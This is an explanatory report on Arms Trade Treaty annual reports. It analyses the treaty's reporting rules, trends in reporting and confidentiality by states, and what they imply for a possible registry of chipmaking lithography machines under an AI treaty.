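# Arms Trade Treaty annual reports, confidential reporting, and what they imply for a registry of chipmaking machines

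## What must states report under the Arms Trade Treaty, and who may read it?

A treaty that limits the development of artificial intelligence might need a registry of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers and are essential for making advanced chips. The registry's designers would have to decide who may read it. Governments have faced a similar decision about their annual reports under the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) every year since 2016, and they have not all made the same choice.

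The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) is the first global, legally binding agreement on the international trade in conventional arms. The UN General Assembly adopted it in April 2013, after negotiating conferences in July 2012 and March 2013 ended without consensus. It entered into force on 24 December 2014, according to Devex's *Arms Trade Treaty Secretariat (ATT)*. In August 2026 it had 118 States Parties (states bound by it), according to *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026), a presentation from the Secretariat, the treaty's small permanent office.

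*The Arms Trade Treaty* (United Nations, 2013) covers eight categories of arms: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles and their launchers, and small arms and light weapons. Members must refuse some exports, such as those that would break a UN arms embargo, and must assess the risks of the rest before licensing them. They must also control exports of ammunition and parts, but need not include either in their yearly reports.

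### Article 13(3), clause by clause

Each state must file an initial report on its laws and export controls within a year of the treaty taking effect for it. It must then report annually on its arms trade under Article 13(3). Article 13(3) is four sentences long, and most of its phrases leave governments some discretion.

The Arms Trade Treaty requires each State Party to report every year, whereas participation in the older UN Register of Conventional Arms is voluntary. A state may submit the same information to both.

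The report covers the preceding calendar year and is due at the Secretariat by 31 May. A shipment that leaves port in January can therefore go unreported for almost seventeen months even if the state meets the deadline. *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett, 2025) explains that in practice the Secretariat allows another seven days, so the working deadline is 7 June. New members get more time before their first report. Colombia, which had joined by the autumn of 2025, owes its first report in May 2027, on its 2026 transfers.

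Under Article 13(3), each state reports its "authorized or actual" exports and imports. Authorised transfers are those the government has licensed, and actual transfers are those that took place. If a government licenses the export of a hundred rifles and only sixty are shipped, it may report either number. Alexandra Marksteiner of the ATT Monitor, a civil-society project that analyses the reports, pointed out at the United Nations' *Launch of the 2026 Arms Trade Treaty Monitor report* (2026) that authorisations are at times higher than actual transfers. The treaty also counts transit, trans-shipment and brokering as transfers, but the article requires states to report only exports and imports.

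Reports "may exclude commercially sensitive or national security information", but the treaty defines neither kind. A state needs no approval to withhold such information, and the article does not require it to say that it has done so.

### Available to whom?

The most important sentence for a registry is "Reports shall be made available, and distributed to States Parties by the Secretariat." This wording leaves unclear whether the public may see the reports.

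On one reading, the comma separates two duties. The Secretariat makes the reports available, with no limit on the audience, and also distributes them to States Parties. If "available" already meant "available to States Parties", the second verb would add very little. The United Nations text does name a restricted audience elsewhere. Under Article 5(4) the Secretariat makes national control lists (the lists of goods that need an export licence) "available to other States Parties", and under Article 18 it does the same with the list of national contact points. The drafters attached no such limit to "available" in the sentence on reports, which supports this reading.

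On the narrower reading, "to States Parties" governs both verbs, so reports need only be made available to those states. Article 5(4) also supports this reading because it encourages states to make their control lists "publicly available". The drafters wrote "publicly" when they had the public in mind, and even then they only encouraged publication. Article 1 does name transparency among the treaty's purposes, but as a means of "building confidence among States Parties", and governments can build confidence in one another without making their reports public.

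Without a dependable account of what delegations argued about this sentence in 2012 and 2013, any interpretation has to rest on the wording, which doesn't fully settle the question. The grammar seems to favor the wider reading slightly, but in practice a reporting form established the narrower one.

States Parties introduced a recommended template for annual reports at their second conference, in 2016, and revised it at their seventh, in 2021. A marked-up draft of the ATT Secretariat's *Annual Reporting Template* contains both the old and new wording. A government previously had "the option" of marking a form for distribution to other States Parties only, but under the new wording it "must indicate" whether the Secretariat may publish the form.

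Before this edit, a government that ticked nothing had asked for no restriction, so its report was published by default. Now it has to answer yes or no, and the ATT Secretariat's *How to submit a report* asks states that want their reports in the public area of the website to say so when they submit. Together, these mean that a government now requests publication.

The ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting prepares guidance and templates for the yearly conference. Its *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026) records that several delegations called for better public availability of reports at a meeting in March 2026. These calls do not amount to a legal challenge to the tick box. A government that chooses confidentiality today is following the form that the States Parties endorsed.

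### Public, confidential, withheld

Talk of "secret" arms reports tends to run two different things together.

Public reports go on the open part of the treaty's website, and confidential reports go in a restricted area of the same site. The Stimson Center's *Private ATT Reporting* (2025) calls confidential reports "private" and defines them as available only to the Secretariat and the other States Parties. The treaty has 118 States Parties, so 117 other governments can read each confidential report.

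Withheld information, by contrast, appears in no report, so no other government learns it through the treaty. Stohl and Bramlett give examples from public reports on 2024 transfers. Belgium listed an export of Sidewinder missiles to Ukraine but withheld the number "for security reasons". Poland noted in its report that its data did not include donations to Ukraine.

A confidential report can therefore tell other governments more than a public one. If a government enters a number of missiles in a confidential report, 117 other governments can look it up. Belgium's report is public but leaves out its number of missiles, so nobody can look it up there. A government may also file confidentially and still leave items out, and outsiders cannot tell how often that happens.

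Even attentive readers mistake confidential reports for missing ones. At the launch of the 2026 Monitor, a journalist asked why China and Brazil had not reported their exports. Marksteiner answered that they had, but in the restricted part of the website. The Monitor's map showed them in the same dark grey as countries that had sent nothing. *Understanding ATT Reporting Challenges* (Stohl and Bramlett, 2025) lists the difference between public and private reporting among the things that confuse governments, along with the difference between actual and authorised transfers.

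The Secretariat must distribute every annual report it receives under Article 13(3) to the States Parties. The treaty therefore offers no direct precedent for a lithography registry whose secretariat keeps the data from its members.

### What the form asks for

States do not have to use the template, but most do. Of the 50 public reports on 2024 transfers that Stohl and Bramlett examined, 40 used the 2021 version. Five came through an online tool, and four reused the state's submission to the UN Register. South Africa adapted the older template.

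The cover page of the ATT Secretariat's *Annual Reporting Template* (2021) has fields for a contact person and the date, and yes-or-no boxes to show whether the submission contains exports, imports, a "nil" report on either, or national definitions of the arms categories. In a separate box, the government indicates whether it has withheld commercially sensitive or security-related data. A government that ticks "yes" may explain what it left out, but need not.

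Two tables follow, one for exports and one for imports. Each has its own box on whether the Secretariat may publish it, so a government can make only one public, as Finland did with its exports table for 2023. Each table also has a place for the government to state what it counts as a transfer: the item crossing a border, a change of ownership, a change of control, or something else.

For each category of arms the government then enters

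- whether the figures are authorised or actual transfers,
- the number of items or their value (one is enough),
- the final importing state, or the exporting state in the import table.

The rest is optional, including the model, the state of origin when that is not the exporter, and any comments. States may report small arms and light weapons as one total, without separating pistols, rifles and machine guns. A government can meet the minimum by stating that it exported two battle tanks to a given country, without saying which tanks. The template has no field for a serial number, the end user, or the item's current location. Article 12 encourages states to include the model and the end user in their own records, which they must keep for at least ten years, but they do not have to copy those details into the report.

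Australia's report on 2023 is uneven in detail, even though the government took some trouble over it. It lists a single Leopard AS1 tank for the United Kingdom and a vintage cannon worth $300 for New Zealand. But its export figures for small arms and light weapons are based on permits rather than shipments, and some permits run for several years. The line for the United States gives 5,525 items under 16 permits and does not show what kinds of weapon these were or how many left Australia.

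After the first round of reports, BICC (2016), a German peace research institute, argued that the template's central parameters had to be standardised, or nobody could compare one state's report with another's. These parameters included actual or authorised transfers, number or value, and the reporting period. The 2021 template still offers a choice on the first two, though its notes call it "highly desirable" that a state keep to its choice between authorised and actual transfers.

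A state that had no exports, or no imports, during the year must still file a nil report saying so. For 2024, Madagascar, Monaco, Palau and Sierra Leone filed public nil reports on both, and nine other states did so for exports alone. Filing one takes a small country perhaps an afternoon, and without it readers can't tell whether the state had no transfers or many.

### What the Secretariat may do with a report

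Article 18 gives the Secretariat five tasks, which it has to carry out "within a minimized structure":

1. receive the reports, make them available and distribute them;
2. keep the list of national contact points;
3. match states that need help with states that offer it;
4. support the yearly conference;
5. perform other duties that the conference gives it.

None of the Secretariat's first four duties lets it verify a report. It has no authority to request a licence file, check an exporter's figure with the importer, or inspect anything. The treaty also sets no penalty for a missing report. Under Article 14, each state enforces its own national laws. Disputes over the treaty go to arbitration only if both sides agree.

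The fifth task allows the States Parties to give the Secretariat more work without amending the treaty. They have done so, but they have not asked it to check whether reports are true. In its account of its year, the ATT Secretariat (2026) lists its additional responsibilities as a trust fund for assistance projects, a sponsorship programme that pays for delegates to attend meetings, and a support project with European Union money. On reporting, its staff sent reminders before deadlines, posted the reports they received, reworked the guidance and developed an online course. According to an ATT Secretariat summary of one treaty meeting, a participant asked what systems were in place to ensure that the reports were true.

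### Three counts of the same reports

Figures on ATT reporting come from three sources. The Secretariat presents a count at the treaty's meetings. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, publishes an analysis each autumn, and the ATT Monitor publishes one in August, around the time of the yearly conference. Their figures often differ by a few percentage points, usually for mundane reasons.

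Published reporting rates differ mainly because the reports were counted on different dates. For 2024 transfers, 113 states had to submit a report. Stohl and Bramlett found 72 reports (64%) on 5 October 2025. The Monitor's 2026 edition lists 77 (68%), and Control Arms' *Agenda Item 6* (2026) repeats that figure, noting that it holds as of the cut-off date for the analysis. Nijs had found 78 (69%) by 27 August 2026. All three counts are correct, because late reports keep arriving for years. The rate for 2021 transfers was 62% when the Secretariat first presented it to the Working Group and had reached 72% by March 2026. A chart of current rates will therefore tend to understate the latest year's eventual rate.

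Delays in posting have a smaller effect. Stimson has traditionally counted a report as on time if it was on the Secretariat's website on 7 June, but a report that arrived on 6 June might not have been posted by then. For 2023, this method gave an on-time rate of 44%, while the Secretariat's figure was 46%. For 2025, the Monitor gives 40% and the Secretariat 41%, a difference that one report would explain.

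Lesotho, Liberia, Moldova, Paraguay and Switzerland also reported on 2015, although they did not yet have to. Stimson and the Secretariat both exclude these five from the reporting rate, which gives 53 reports out of 61 due, or 87%. Counting the five as reports received but not as reports due would raise the rate to 95%. The newest members do not have to report yet, so only 115 of the 118 States Parties in August 2026 had to report on 2025.

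The Secretariat can see more of what the reports contain than Stimson and the Monitor can. Those two can count confidential reports, because the Secretariat discloses which states have filed them, but they cannot read them. Their findings about the detail in the reports are based only on the public ones.

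## Are fewer states reporting, and are more of them late?

More governments report under the treaty now than in its first years. About 80 have reported for each year from 2020 to 2023, compared with 53 for 2015. But membership has grown faster, so the share of members that report has fallen. The share that report on time has fluctuated without a clear trend.

Nijs presented the latest full series at the treaty's yearly conference on 27 August 2026. The counts include both confidential and public reports, but exclude nine that governments sent before they were required to report. All rates are shares of the reports due.

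| Year of transfers | Reports due | Reports submitted | Submission rate, August 2026 | Submission rate at first conference after deadline | On-time rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 61 | 53 | 87% | 72% | 49% |
| 2016 | 75 | 59 | 79% | 63% | 41% |
| 2017 | 89 | 67 | 75% | 54% | 42% |
| 2018 | 92 | 72 | 78% | 60% | 50% |
| 2019 | 97 | 75 | 77% | not shown | 38% |
| 2020 | 105 | 79 | 75% | 54% | 44% |
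| 2021 | 110 | 80 | 73% | 57% | 44% |
| 2022 | 110 | 80 | 73% | 58% | 35% |
| 2023 | 112 | 81 | 72% | 57% | 46% |
| 2024 | 113 | 78 | 69% | 64% | 44% |
| 2025 | 115 | 70 | 61% | 61% | 41% |

### How many reports arrive on time

The on-time rate shows no clear decline. It was 49% for the first reports and 41% for the latest, but it rose and fell in between. It peaked at 50% with the reports on 2018 and dropped twelve points the next year. It reached its low of 35% with the reports on 2022, then rose to 46% the year after. A straight line fitted through all eleven figures falls by about a third of a percentage point a year. That slope could easily be chance, because the rate can change by ten points or more from one year to the next.

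The reports on 2019 were due in May 2020, in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, which may account for that year's drop. There is no such obvious explanation for 2022.

At the launch of the 2026 Monitor, Marksteiner said the on-time reporting rate had fallen to 40%, from 44% for both 2023 and 2024, according to *Inquiète, la Suisse observe l'opacité des ventes d'armes*, a report in the Swiss newspaper Blick. This time 46 governments met the deadline, four fewer than the year before, which accounts for nearly all of the fall.

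On-time rates from different documents may not be comparable, because the Secretariat changed the denominator in the spring of 2026. It used to divide the on-time reports by the reports received, and it now divides them by the reports due. For 2024 transfers, 50 reports arrived on time. Nijs gave this as 69% in August 2025, when the Secretariat had received 72 reports, as 65% in March 2026, after five more late reports had come in, and as 44% in August 2026, because 113 reports were due. Measured against reports due, the on-time rate fell from 44% for 2024 to 41% for 2025. Comparing the March figure for 2024 with the August figure for 2025 would wrongly suggest a fall from 65% to 41%.

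The number of reports due is the better denominator here because it doesn't change when late reports arrive and it includes the reports owed by states that send nothing.

### Why the submission rate seems to fall

The submission rate in the table drops from 87% for 2015 to 61% for 2025, but this doesn't by itself show ten years of decline. Late reports raise a year's rate, and states have had more than ten years to file them for 2015 but less than three months for 2025.

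The reporting rate for 2023 depends on when it is counted. Governments owed 112 reports for that year. The Secretariat had 64 when the conference met in August 2024, 71 in early 2025, 77 by August 2025 and 81 by August 2026. The rate therefore rose from 57% to 72% in two years, and about a fifth of the 81 reports came in after the August 2024 conference.

Some reports arrive years late. Stohl and Bramlett count 28 overdue reports that governments sent between October 2024 and October 2025. Guatemala sent six of these, including one on 2017 transfers that had been due in May 2018. Another eleven overdue reports arrived between March and August 2026, all from the Bahamas, Samoa and Seychelles. These eleven raised the number of reports for each year from 2017 to 2024.

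A fairer comparison uses the rate at the first conference after each deadline. The conference has always met between late August and mid-September, so each year's reports are compared at roughly the same age. This rate fell from 72% to 54% over the first three years, then stayed between 54% and 60% for the reports on 2017 to 2023. The two latest rates, 64% and 61%, are the highest since the reports on 2016.

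The series has no figure for 2019 because the members held their 2020 conference in writing. Stohl and Bramlett, who do their own count each autumn, found a reporting rate of 54% for 2019. Their autumn rates averaged 58% for the reports on 2017 to 2023, and the rate for the reports on 2024 was 64%.

The early drop looks real, though the conference dates probably make it look slightly larger than it was. According to the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026), the 2017 conference opened on 11 September and the 2018 conference on 20 August, so governments had three more weeks to submit their 2016 reports before the count than they had for their 2017 reports.

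Civil-society accounts tend to overlook that late reports keep raising each year's count. ATT Monitor's *The 2026 Report* (2026) notes that more reports on 2024 had arrived than at the same point a year earlier, and also calls the overall rate for 2024 the lowest yet. Both statements can be true, but the second compares a recent count with counts that have had up to nine more years to grow. Reporting on 2024 compares well with reporting on 2023 at the same point after the deadline. The rate for 2024 was 68% in March 2026, against 63% for 2023 at the equivalent meeting a year earlier, and both rates had reached 69% by the second August after their deadlines. Stohl and Bramlett likewise wrote in August 2025 that compliance had "steadily decreased since reporting began". Their November report repeated the point but acknowledged the effect of late reports in a footnote.

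Late reports have so far added between 15 and 21 percentage points to the first-conference rate of every year up to 2023 for which the Secretariat has one. If they add 15 points to the 61% for 2025, the rate will reach about 76%, close to the current rates for 2018, 2019 and 2020. That may be optimistic, because the rate for 2024 gained only five points in its first twelve months, whereas the rate for 2023 gained twelve. More governments had reported on 2024 by the first conference, so fewer were left to report late.

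### What new members do to the rate

Late reports don't explain the whole fall in reporting. The number of states required to report has almost doubled, from 61 to 115, and those that joined later report much less often than the original ones.

As a first comparison, 49 of the 53 states that reported on 2015 had also reported on 2023, or just over 92%, according to Stohl and Bramlett's data of October 2025. All states together had filed 77 of the 112 reports due for 2023, so the other 59 states had filed 28, or about 47% of theirs.

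This comparison is somewhat unfair to the 59, because states are in the first group only if they reported. Eight of the 59 were also early members, which owed a report on 2015 but had not sent it. Seven of them (the Bahamas, Guyana, Guinea, Grenada, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines) had not reported on 2023 either. The other 51 states all joined later, and 27 or 28 of them, a little over half, had reported on 2023. Leaving out the eight therefore narrows the gap, but it stays wide.

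The Secretariat has run a cleaner test, which avoids the selection problem by taking all 61 states that owed a report on 2015, whether they sent one or not. In March 2026, according to the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting, 83% of those 61 had reported on 2024, against 68% of all states. About half of the other 52 must therefore have reported. The overall rate is the average of the two groups, weighted by their size:

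(61 × 83% + 52 × 50%) ÷ 113 ≈ 68%

The same 61 states have an 87% reporting rate for 2015. Their rate therefore fell by about four points between 2015 and 2024, though late reports may still reduce that drop. The rate for all states fell by 19 points over the same period. On these figures, roughly 15 of the 19 points come from the addition of states that report less, and about four from the original members reporting less than they used to.

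The Secretariat's explanation is that many of the newer members joined without an established national system for controlling arms transfers. A government that does not yet license its imports properly will struggle to compile figures on them. Newer members owe the same reports as older ones, but their difficulties mean the treaty's reporting rate can fall whenever membership grows, even if no existing member changes its behaviour.

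### The states that had never reported

By October 2025, 23 of the 113 states that owed at least one report had never sent any. Twelve were in Africa, six in the Americas, two each in Asia and Europe, and one in Oceania. The United Nations classes 17 of them (74%) as least developed countries, small island developing states, or both. The other six were Andorra, Gabon, Ghana, Lebanon, Namibia and San Marino.

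Most of the 23 states on the list had owed reports for a long time. Those in Africa owed an average of 6.7 reports and those in the Americas 9.7. Guinea and four Caribbean states had missed all ten. Stohl and Bramlett's figures for each country add up to 161 missing reports from these 23 states, out of 259 missing from all members since reporting began. So a fifth of the members accounted for more than 60% of the missing reports. Another 23 states had sent some reports but not all, and 67 had sent every one.

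Small and poor countries can report on time. Nine least developed or small island states were among the 50 that met the deadline for reports on 2024, including Lesotho, Sierra Leone and Palau. Germany and the United Kingdom missed it and reported later that summer or in early autumn. France had not reported by 5 October 2025, and its report on 2023 had also been overdue. France gives its parliament an annual report on its arms transfers, as its delegation explained to the Working Group in March 2026, so a lack of data is very unlikely to have been the obstacle.

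Counting reports also gives every missing report the same weight. Readers lose far more information about the arms trade from one late report by France, a large arms exporter, than from all four reports owed by Niue, a Pacific island with a very small population.

The list of states that have never reported had 25 names in October 2024. The Philippines, the Bahamas and Guyana then came off it by filing their first reports, and Andorra joined it after missing its first deadline, which left 23. The Bahamas and Guyana filed nine years after their first deadline. At the August 2026 conference, Control Arms (2026) congratulated the Central African Republic and Togo on their first reports, so at most 21 of those 23 states have still never reported. The share of states with a complete record rose from 59% in August 2025 to 63% in March 2026.

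Many of the states that don't report also miss the treaty's meetings. The ATT Secretariat's attendance list for the August 2026 conference includes only nine of the 23, and none of the six from the Americas. Of the other 95 States Parties, 82 came. The Central African Republic and Togo both attended. Attendance may well help states report, because delegates hear about deadlines and meet people who can assist them. But a ministry with too few staff to fill in a form probably has nobody to send to Geneva either, so we can't tell from the attendance list whether attending makes states more likely to report.

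### The reasons governments give

There is less evidence on why states report late or not at all than on how often they do so, and there is least on the states that matter most here, those that don't report. During 2024 and early 2025 Stohl and Bramlett sent a short questionnaire to governments with reporting problems, asking among other things why they had not reported. Two returned it. An earlier study, the Stimson Center's *Taking Stock of ATT Reporting Trends and Challenges* (2022), had answers from 35 states and follow-up interviews with some of them. But governments that answer questionnaires are likely to be the ones that also answer the Secretariat, so researchers are partly guessing about the rest.

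The most common complaint is a shortage of staff. In some countries, no official is assigned to prepare the report. In others, the person who prepares it has several competing deadlines, and the knowledge of how to do it is lost when that person leaves. Stohl and Bramlett consider the lack of resources and capacity the fundamental issue behind many of the problems.

The data can also be hard to assemble. The figures may be spread across several ministries, and sometimes private companies, in formats that don't match the treaty's categories. One agency may keep a database that the others cannot open. Paraguay told the Working Group in March 2026 that it has digital systems that can trace a weapon from import to end user, but still finds it hard to combine information from different institutions and to reconcile administrative records with customs data. Paraguay sent its reports on 2020 to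 2023 late, all within about a year, and then met the deadline for 2024.

Cameroon took a more basic approach to the same problem by producing a manual that sets out who collects which information for the report. It did this with money from the treaty's trust fund and help from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The institute advised other countries to build the process around the data sources they already have and to raise difficult decisions early.

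Some governments decide not to report. Stohl and Bramlett list worries about releasing sensitive information, domestic laws that forbid its release, political interference, armed conflict, and lack of interest. It's hard to say how common these reasons are. A diplomat can admit to a staff shortage without embarrassment, and doing so may bring in funding, but it's more awkward to say that the government doesn't think the report is worth the trouble. The reasons governments give in public are therefore probably skewed towards lack of capacity.

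The European Union seems to suspect as much. At the August 2026 conference it asked for political outreach alongside technical help, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes for arms trade transparency, backing global solutions to reporting failures* (2026). It also suggested that groups of states in the same region could report at the same time to build confidence. That would help mainly where governments don't want to be the first among their neighbours to disclose what they buy.

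### No cost to staying silent

The treaty has no penalty for a missing report, and the August 2026 conference did not add one in its ten decisions on transparency and reporting. The members repeated their "expectation" that everyone would report promptly, and told states having difficulty to use the trust fund and a database that matches requests for help with offers.

Few states have taken up that help. The Secretariat told the Working Group in March 2026 that it would respond to five requests in the database, some of which may not be about reporting. At the same meeting the chair asked delegations for new ways to promote reporting, and nobody proposed any. Use of the online reporting tool, which was meant to make reporting easier, fell from 13 reports on 2018 to six on 2025. In a survey that 20 states answered, governments attributed this mostly to a lack of awareness or training, and to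 a preference for a document they can edit offline.

Outsiders have suggested ways to put pressure on states that don't report. In 2016 BICC proposed that governments consider a country's reporting record when choosing arms-trade partners, which could give a large importer a real incentive to report. Stohl and Bramlett made the much milder proposal that the Secretariat clearly mark on its public website which states are up to date with their reports. Discussions of a future strategy for the treaty have also tended towards a milder approach. Wilton Park's *Transparency and reporting and use of information*, a paper on that strategy, favours presenting transparency as a benefit to the reporting state and seeking improvements that place no "undue burdens" on members.

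This treaty has never had a penalty, so nobody can tell from it whether one would work. But every year, about half or more of the governments have missed a legally binding deadline. Some of them have well-staffed ministries and publish similar figures at home, so extra staff and better databases would not have made them report on time.

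## How many reports are kept from the public, by whom and why?

About three in ten of the annual reports that governments now send are confidential, up from under one in ten of the first reports, which covered 2015. The table below gives the share for each year, as Nijs presented it in August 2026. Each percentage matches only one whole number of reports, so the table also shows how many were confidential and how many public. The last column gives the shares that Stohl and Bramlett found in October 2025.

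| Year of transfers | Reports submitted | Confidential share, August 2026 | Confidential reports | Public reports | Confidential share, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 53 | 8% | 4 | 49 | 7% |
| 2016 | 59 | 12% | 7 | 52 | 11% |
| 2017 | 67 | 15% | 10 | 57 | 14% |
| 2018 | 72 | 22% | 16 | 56 | 21% |
| 2019 | 75 | 29% | 22 | 53 | 29% |
| 2020 | 79 | 35% | 28 | 51 | 34% |
| 2021 | 80 | 34% | 27 | 53 | 32% |
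| 2022 | 80 | 33% | 26 | 54 | 31% |
| 2023 | 81 | 30% | 24 | 57 | 26% |
| 2024 | 78 | 31% | 24 | 54 | 31% |
| 2025 | 70 | 30% | 21 | 49 | not yet due |

The confidential share rose every year up to the reports on 2020, by between three and seven percentage points each time. Since then it has stayed between 30% and 34%. The number of public reports has been between 49 and 57 in all eleven years. Governments sent 28 more reports for 2023 than for 2015, and confidential reports make up 20 of that increase.

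### A rise, then a plateau

Confidential reporting grew consistently up to 2020 for annual reports, but not since, though people who follow the treaty often describe it as still growing. Wilton Park wrote in January 2026 of "a consistent trend toward private reporting". In March 2026 the Secretariat told the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting of a "renewed rise", to 31% of reports. By August that rise had mostly disappeared. The shares were 30% for 2023 and 31% for 2024, with 24 confidential reports for each year.

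Wilton Park's description fits the initial reports, which cover states' laws and export controls, somewhat better. According to the Stimson Center, two of the 47 initial reports received by May 2016 were confidential, as were 23 of the 93 received by August 2025. But the latest count is 23 of 94, so this share has levelled off too, at least for now.

The share of a year's reports that are confidential tends to rise as late reports arrive, because governments that report late are more likely to report confidentially. In December 2024 the Stimson Center found that 23% of the reports on 2023 were confidential, and concluded that the trend had "begun to reverse". Twelve overdue reports on 2023 arrived in the year to October 2025, and at least four of them, from Antigua and Barbuda, Guatemala, Paraguay and the Philippines, were confidential. By October 2025 the share had reached 26%, and the Stimson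 Center was calling the trend a plateau. By August 2026 the Secretariat's figure for 2023 was 30%. The share for 2025, now also 30%, may well rise in the same way.

Most of the gap between Stimson's figures and the Secretariat's comes from these late reports. Two smaller differences come from how each counts reports. Stimson appears to include reports that governments sent before they had to, while the Secretariat appears to exclude them. For 2015, for example, four confidential reports make up 7% of the 58 that arrived but 8% of the 53 that were due. Stimson also puts Finland's report on 2023, which was half public, in a separate category, so it isn't part of the 26%.

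### Newcomers and switchers

Some governments chose confidentiality from their first report, and others switched to it after reporting publicly, both of which add to the confidential share.

By 5 October 2025, 22 states had sent confidential reports on 2024. Ten had always reported confidentially: Antigua and Barbuda, Barbados, Brazil, China, Côte d'Ivoire, Guatemala, Nigeria, the Philippines, Seychelles and the State of Palestine. The Bahamas was reporting for the first time. Eight others had moved from public to confidential reporting: Paraguay in 2025, and Albania, Croatia, Georgia, Latvia, Lithuania, Mauritius and Senegal in earlier years. The remaining three were Cyprus and the Maldives, which have each published one report and kept the rest confidential, and Slovakia, which has alternated between public and confidential reporting.

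Cyprus, the Maldives and Slovakia all made their first reports confidential. So 14 of the 22 began that way, and eight began in public.

Newcomers can't explain the whole rise in confidential reporting, because a new state that reports confidentially doesn't reduce the number of public reports. That number fell from 57 for 2017 to 51 for 2020, while the total number of reports rose from 67 to 79. At least six governments that reported publicly for 2017 must have reported confidentially or not at all for 2020.

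States that started reporting late lean towards confidentiality, but not overwhelmingly. At the end of 2021, 30 states had not sent any of the reports they owed, according to the Stimson Center's *Taking Stock of ATT Annual Reports* (2022). By October 2025, nine of them had reported on 2024, five confidentially (the Bahamas, Brazil, Côte d'Ivoire, Guatemala and Seychelles) and four publicly (Botswana, Guyana, Iceland and Lesotho). Five out of nine is well above the overall confidential share of 31%, though nine is a small sample.

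A single country that reports late can also change the figures for earlier years. Antigua and Barbuda filed nothing until 2021 and then filed six reports, covering 2015 to 2020. All six were confidential, so they added one confidential report to every year of the rise.

The Stimson Center counted 42 states that had reported confidentially at least once by August 2025, up from 35 three years earlier. Fifteen had only ever reported confidentially, seven had switched from public to confidential reporting, and three had switched the other way. The remaining 17, the largest group, had alternated between public and confidential reporting with no pattern that the Center could find.

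Most of the large arms exporters in the treaty report publicly. In 2022 the Stimson Center named 17 members that were among the world's 25 largest exporters of major weapons in 2016–20. By October 2025, 14 of them had sent public reports for 2024, Brazil and China had sent confidential ones, and France had sent no report. China's confidential report is probably the most serious loss to outside readers, because China was also among the 25 largest importers. Six of the 22 members that reported confidentially are small island states.

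### Greece, Finland and Slovakia

A government that chooses confidentiality can later reverse the decision. Greece submitted its first report, covering 2016, before it was required to, and made it public. It then reported confidentially for six years. In 2025 it filed its report for 2023 late and its report for 2024 on time, and made both public.

Finland reported publicly for seven years, then made its report on 2022 confidential. For 2023 it published its export data but shared its import data only with other governments. For 2024 it published both, but left out some information.

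Finland's report on 2023 made its exports public but not its imports, which suggests that the government may have been worried about revealing what its own forces were acquiring. A table of exports shows what a country's customers have bought, so if Finland had mainly wanted to protect its customers, or hide its military aid to other countries, it would presumably have restricted the exports. Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Finland has a long border with Russia. The invasion may have influenced Finland's decision, but that is a guess from the timing.

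Slovakia made its first report confidential, published its reports on the next eight years, and then returned to confidential reporting. Its last public report, on 2023, was late and arrived some time after October 2024. By June 2025 it had filed its report on 2024, on time and confidentially, so the government changed its practice within about eight months. The Stimson Center suggests that such changes may follow a change in national policy or simply in who fills in the form, and either would fit Slovakia's case.

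### What governments say about their reasons

Governments rarely explain why they keep their reports from the public. The best evidence on their reasons comes from a survey of 35 states, all but one of them States Parties, by the Stimson Center and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). *Taking Stock of ATT Reporting Trends and Challenges* (Stohl, Fletcher and Yousif, April 2022) reports the results. Officials from 19 of the 35 states also gave follow-up interviews.

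Governments gave four explanations for confidential reports:

- they had reported confidentially by mistake,
- they were concerned about releasing information they regard as sensitive,
- they had security concerns,
- another regional or international agreement obliged them to.

The Stimson Center's factsheets list these reasons but not how many governments gave each one, so readers cannot tell whether many governments cited a mistake or only one did.

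The survey is also getting old. The responses were in by February 2022, and the Center's August 2025 factsheet still relies on them. At least eight of the 22 states that reported confidentially for 2024 had not yet filed a confidential annual report when the survey took place. Brazil, Côte d'Ivoire, Guatemala, Seychelles and the Bahamas had not sent any reports, China did not yet owe one, the Philippines had not joined the treaty, and Paraguay was still reporting publicly. The survey therefore doesn't explain why China and Brazil, the two large exporters in the group, report confidentially.

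Some governments may keep reports confidential by mistake. Stohl (2022), in *Taking Stock of Arms Trade Treaty Reporting*, told the Working Group that some are unsure how confidential reporting differs from leaving information out. An official who wants to protect one contract might restrict the whole report without realising that the treaty lets the government omit that contract and publish the rest. But a mistake is a better explanation for one unusual year than for a government that has made the same choice every time. Cyprus and the Maldives, for example, have each made a single report public, and doing so could equally have been the mistake.

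Sensitivity and security are hard to tell apart in the list, and neither readily explains restricting a whole report, because Article 13(3) already lets governments leave out commercially sensitive and security information. Fifteen of the 50 governments that published reports on 2024 indicated that they had done so. A government that restricts its whole report must therefore think that most of the contents are sensitive, or find it easier to restrict everything than to review it line by line. Most of the contents could be sensitive for a small state, because if its forces own very few heavy weapons, one line in an import table might reveal a good part of what they have. But Jamaica and Palau, which are also small island states, publish their reports.

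Obligations under region-wide agreements probably explain few of the confidential reports. Five European Union members (Croatia, Cyprus, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovakia) reported confidentially on 2024. Eighteen others published their reports, so EU membership evidently doesn't require confidentiality. The remaining four had not reported by October 2025. In West Africa, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Senegal reported confidentially, while Benin and Sierra Leone reported publicly. An agreement between two governments, such as a promise to a supplier, could still require one state to report confidentially without binding its neighbours.

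Wilton Park recorded similar worries in its January 2026 paper. Some states worry about national security or political sensitivities, and some struggle with capacity and administrative burdens. The paper attributes these worries partly to a misunderstanding of what reporting involves. It links them to states' ability to report at all, so they are only indirect evidence of why states keep reports confidential. Administrative burden is a weak reason for confidentiality, because a confidential report takes as much work to compile as a public one, although publication may add a round of approvals. Stohl and Bramlett mention cumbersome procedures for clearing information as an obstacle to initial reports.

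They also mention governments that decide not to send an initial report because their arms controls are weak or missing. Such a government might prefer confidentiality for the same reason and would be unlikely to say so in a survey. That could help explain why states restrict initial reports, which mostly describe laws and procedures. At least 83% of the states with confidential initial reports have described their control systems publicly in reports to the United Nations on small arms.

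While the confidential share was rising, Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar observed in a SIPRI study, *Reporting on Conventional Arms Transfers and Transfer Controls* (August 2020), that many states with the capacity to report and a strong record of doing so appeared to be growing less willing to provide information. Those states cited national security or other sensitivities. The observation covers several reporting schemes, not only this treaty, but reluctance fits the cases of Latvia and Croatia better than a lack of administrative capacity does.

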